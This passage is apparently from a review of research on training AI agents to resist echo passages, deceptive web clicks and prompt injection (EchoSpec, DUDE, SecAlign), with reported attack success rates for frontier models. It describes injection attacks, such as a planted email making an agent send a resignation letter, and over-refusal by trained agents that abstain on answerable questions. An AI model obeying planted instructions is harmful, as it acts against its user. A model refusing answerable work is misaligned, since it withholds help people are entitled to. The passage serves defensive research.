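Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that an agent sometimes shows, and untrained agents rarely search past the echoes. The first stage therefore gives the agent examples to imitate. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, answered the training questions with the help of a note naming the articles it needed. The researchers kept 3,582 runs in which it reached the right outcome, searched for each article only after its name had appeared in the question or an earlier result, and never mentioned the note. They then removed the note from these runs and trained the smaller model on them.

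The second stage is reinforcement learning with a more detailed reward than Search-R1's:

- A right answer earns 1 if the agent has retrieved the primary source and 0.25 if it hasn't.
- Abstaining earns 1 if the evidence is missing and 0 if the question is answerable.
- A wrong answer costs λ, which the researchers set to 0.1.

The agent also gets a bonus for retrieving the primary source and the articles that lead to it, whatever it then answers.

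### When is it worth answering?

Suppose the agent has retrieved the primary source and its answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0 on an answerable question, so answering is better when p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, or

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The bonus for retrieval doesn't affect this comparison, because the agent receives it either way.

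| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary outcome reward) | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |

With λ = 3, one wrong answer cancels out three right ones. An agent that is 60% sure a boot shop is genuine should recommend it if λ is 1 but abstain if λ is 3. *EchoSpec* sets λ to a lenient 0.1, so an agent that has read the source should still answer when it is only 10% sure. A right answer without the source earns only 0.25, which gives the agent a reason to keep searching and raises the threshold for answering to 0.1/(0.25 + 0.1), or about 29%.

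The formula describes what the reward favors, but a trained agent will follow it only as well as it can estimate its own chance of being right. GRPO, a common training method, can also remove the effect of λ altogether. It compares several attempts at the same question by subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose three attempts abstain and earn 0, while three give wrong answers and earn −λ. The average is −λ/2 and the standard deviation is λ/2, so the abstentions score +1 and the wrong answers −1, whether λ is 0.1 or 3. When the researchers used GRPO with λ = 0.1, the agent soon abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions. They solved the problem by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

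### What the training achieved

With the full method, deference to eight echoes fell to 29–31% on the three models tested. The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B. TrustRAG, mentioned earlier, is the filter that removes clusters of similar passages.

| Version | Deference to eight echoes | Found the primary source despite eight echoes | Right answer despite eight echoes | Abstained when evidence was deleted |
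|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Outcome reward | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| New reward without the examples | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| Examples only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| Full *EchoSpec* training | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |
| No further training, with TrustRAG | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 48.0% |
| Full *EchoSpec* training, with TrustRAG | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% | 36.5% |

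The new reward did not reduce deference until the agent had examples to imitate. The penalty for wrong answers did not cause the improvement either. With λ set to zero, deference was still 29.3%, but abstention when evidence had been deleted fell to 20.6%. So the agent seems to have learned to search past echoes mainly from the examples and from practice on altered collections, while the penalty taught it to abstain.

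TrustRAG alone reduced deference more than the training did, but it doesn't help an agent find the sources that the echoes displaced. The trained agent found the primary source more than twice as often and gave more correct answers. Combining the two worked best, which makes sense because the filter can remove echoes while the training helps the agent find the primary source.

Even so, the trained agent missed the primary source in about three quarters of cases with eight echoes. It was a small model answering hard questions, and it was right only about 27% of the time without any echoes. *EchoSpec* trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about how much the leading models of December 2026 would gain from training.

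### A judge for clicks

*Don't Click That* introduces DUDE, a system that trains a separate model to judge each click before the agent makes it. The judge receives a screenshot, the user's task and the location of the proposed click. It classifies the click as legitimate, deceptive or ineffective, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. If it rejects the click, the agent tries something else.

The judge receives a reward of γ for a correct verdict and −α × ω × γ for a wrong one. The factor α depends on the click's position and the size of the relevant area. The weight ω is 10 for approving a deceptive click, 1 for rejecting a legitimate one, and between 1 and 2 for misjudging an ineffective one.

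This works much like *EchoSpec*'s penalty. If α is 1 and the click must be either legitimate or deceptive, confidently approving it has a positive expected reward only when p − 10(1 − p) is above zero, where p is the chance that the click is legitimate. The judge should therefore be more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure that a click is legitimate before confidently approving it. When an experiment removed the unequal weights, the judge's approval rate for deceptive clicks rose from 9.75% to 27.53%.

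A second stage changes only the judge's instructions. Another model analyzes the judge's mistakes, writes guidance on how to avoid them, and revises the guidance until every mistake is corrected or a set number of rounds has passed.

The researchers tested DUDE on 200 tasks from a benchmark they built from real and generated web pages. These are the results with the better of two judges, which was based on the model UI-TARS-1.5-7B:

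| Agent | Task success, no judge | Task success, DUDE | Deceived, no judge | Deceived, DUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 43.5% | 58.0% | 23.5% | 1.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 9.5% | 60.5% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.5% | 63.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Only the first row is very informative about deception. The other two agents could hardly do the tasks without help, and GLM spent about 86.5% of its runs clicking on parts of the page that did nothing. An agent like that is rarely deceived because it rarely makes progress on the task. Most of GLM's improvement came from a judge telling it that it had missed the button.

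The fall for UI-TARS is large, from 23.5% (47 tasks) to 1.5% (three tasks), but it is unclear how much of it is due to training. The paper attributes its main results to the written guidance alone, although the figures for one combination of agent and judge are identical to those it reports for both stages together. It also gives a limit of three steps per task but reports averages of 16 to 29 steps for the agents without a judge.

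When the researchers tested the two stages separately on Qwen3-VL-4B with a smaller judge, deception rose from 2.0% to 5.5% with training alone and to 4.5% with guidance alone, but fell to zero with both. The researchers say that the trained judge was overconfident and that the untrained one couldn't apply the guidance to complex pages. A simpler explanation is that the agent got further and so had more chances to meet a trick, since its success rate rose from 6.5% to 28.0% with training and to 15.5% with guidance. The counts are also small. Out of 200 tasks, the agent was deceived in four with neither stage, 11 with training, nine with guidance and none with both.

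### Training against injected instructions

Training data is easy to make for injected instructions. SecAlign, which researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta proposed in 2024, takes an ordinary request with some accompanying text, such as a customer review to summarize, and inserts a second request into the text. It then pairs a good response, which summarizes the review, with a bad one, which obeys the inserted request. StruQ, an earlier method from the same line of work, trained models only on the good responses.

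SecAlign uses both, through a method called direct preference optimization. For an input x, it minimizes

−log σ(β × [log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and β is a setting that controls the strength of the comparison. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model in training becomes more likely than the original to give the good response and less likely to give the bad one.

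The SecAlign researchers reported that attack success rates fell below 10% for a range of injections, including some much more sophisticated than those in the training data. In 2025 they released Meta SecAlign, an open-weight model based on Llama 3.3 with a separate input channel for untrusted text. Its training examples were general instructions, but it also became more resistant to injections when calling tools and browsing the web. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues still got past it with adaptive attacks, as they did with 11 other defenses.

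Large AI companies try to keep up with such attackers by automating the attacks. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it does this for its browser agent Atlas. A language model trained by reinforcement learning writes an injection, tests it in a simulated run of the agent, and revises it based on the agent's response. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that worked. In one successful attack, a planted email made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

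Google used automated attacks to train Gemini 2.5, including scenarios in which an attacker plants text to make the model email them someone's private information. Anthropic puts prompt injections into simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards Claude for refusing to follow them.

### The latest reported rates

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports results that OpenAI published on October 7, 2026. GPT-6 Sol's robustness score was 99.99% for direct injection but 97.13% for indirect injection, the kind a web page can carry. If these scores are the shares of attacks that failed, about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks worked, compared with 1 in 35 indirect attacks. At that rate, an average planted instruction that reached 1,000 such agents would mislead about 29 of them.

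Anthropic reported that the largest improvements in agent safety from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, released in July 2026, were in resistance to injection. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios mentioned earlier, but if the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence. The Decoder describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, so the result may not hold when the model runs in another company's software.

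| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
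| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |

The first row isn't comparable with the rest because OpenAI used a different test. In the last two rows, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card, the same model never failed in one environment and usually failed in the other. A model's resistance therefore depends heavily on the setting, and a single percentage can't describe it.

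Resistance to injection doesn't improve with every release. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes them as the company's most robust models yet on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors ten weeks later, so these results don't cover the company's newest models.

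Google's leading models are also vulnerable. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests whether attacks can cause serious harm, including data theft and ransomware, during long office tasks. In one such task, the agent analyzes a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. That is a good sign for the model's resistance to the attacks in other benchmarks, but a benchmark may record no successful attacks only because its attacks were too weak.

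Published rates can also combine the effects of training and of filters around the model. Anthropic separated the two for its Chrome extension by testing models alone and with two generations of safeguards. The attacker in these tests was a program that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. Such a program is harder to resist than a fixed list of attacks, but the tests don't show how the models would handle an entirely new technique.

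### Do the gains carry over to other lures?

The benefit of training partly carries over to unfamiliar lures of the same type. *EchoSpec* trained Qwen2.5-7B on echoes written by Qwen3-32B. On new questions, the trained agent's deference was 19.0% with echoes from Qwen3-32B and 38.8% with echoes from Phi-4, which were not used in training. Without the training, the figures were 57.1% and 60.5%. The trained agent found the primary source almost equally often with either model's echoes. The difference arose mostly when it missed the source, because it was then much less likely to abstain if the wording was unfamiliar.

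Changing the search method mattered less. Deference stayed between 25% and 30% when the researchers replaced the retriever with a different embedding model or with the keyword formula BM25. DUDE's written guidance also modestly lowered deception, from 25.0% to 19.4%, in a closed-source model that was not used to produce it.

There is less reason to expect training against planted instructions to help against false claims. SecAlign can label a response as bad because it obeys the wrong person. If a page falsely claims that a fake boot shop is the official stockist, an agent that recommends the shop is still obeying its user. To label that response as bad, somebody has to know that the claim is false. *EchoSpec* avoids this problem by building collections in which the truth is known, but this is much harder to do for product recommendations or medical advice.

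The available evidence also suggests that resisting hidden instructions and questioning false claims are separate skills. In SearchGEO, Gemini 3 Flash was much more likely to accept a hidden false claim than to follow a hidden instruction. Mythos 5.1 was better at resisting injections, but one of its relative weaknesses in Anthropic's behavioral tests was accepting claims of authorization that it couldn't verify.

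Even training on false claims may not prepare an agent for a planter who controls the primary source. *EchoSpec* teaches agents to trust that source over any number of echoes, and when the researchers edited it, they counted the edited answer as correct. This is sensible if the source has been updated, but it would also reward an agent for believing a vandalized wiki page. An invented brand or metric poses a similar problem, since its only primary source may be the planter's own site. *EchoSpec*'s tests used Wikipedia and did not cover such cases.

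### The price of caution

Training can also make an agent refuse too often. After *EchoSpec*'s training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 27.8% of questions whose evidence was intact, and Llama-3.1-8B on 25.0%. Qwen's rate was only about ten points higher when the evidence was missing. Many of its refusals therefore had little to do with whether the answer was available.

On seven ordinary question sets, the trained Qwen model answered 34.9% of questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. But it refused some questions, and it was right on 47.1% of those it answered. Search-R1 got about 22% of the refused questions right. If the trained model would have done equally well on them, the formula above makes refusing worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.28 times the reward for a right one (0.22/0.78). Medical advice easily meets that condition, though trivia questions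 may not.

Defenses against deception can also make agents worse at legitimate tasks. In DUDE, a weaker judge based on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model checked UI-TARS's clicks and eliminated deception, but task success fell from 43.5% to 35.5%. The larger judge let three deceptive clicks through and raised task success to 58.0%. In SearchGEO, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided every invented brand but also rejected some real software as fake. An agent that refused everything would get the best score on an evaluation that counts only successful attacks, so tests of a newly trained agent should include honest pages and real shops as well as lures.
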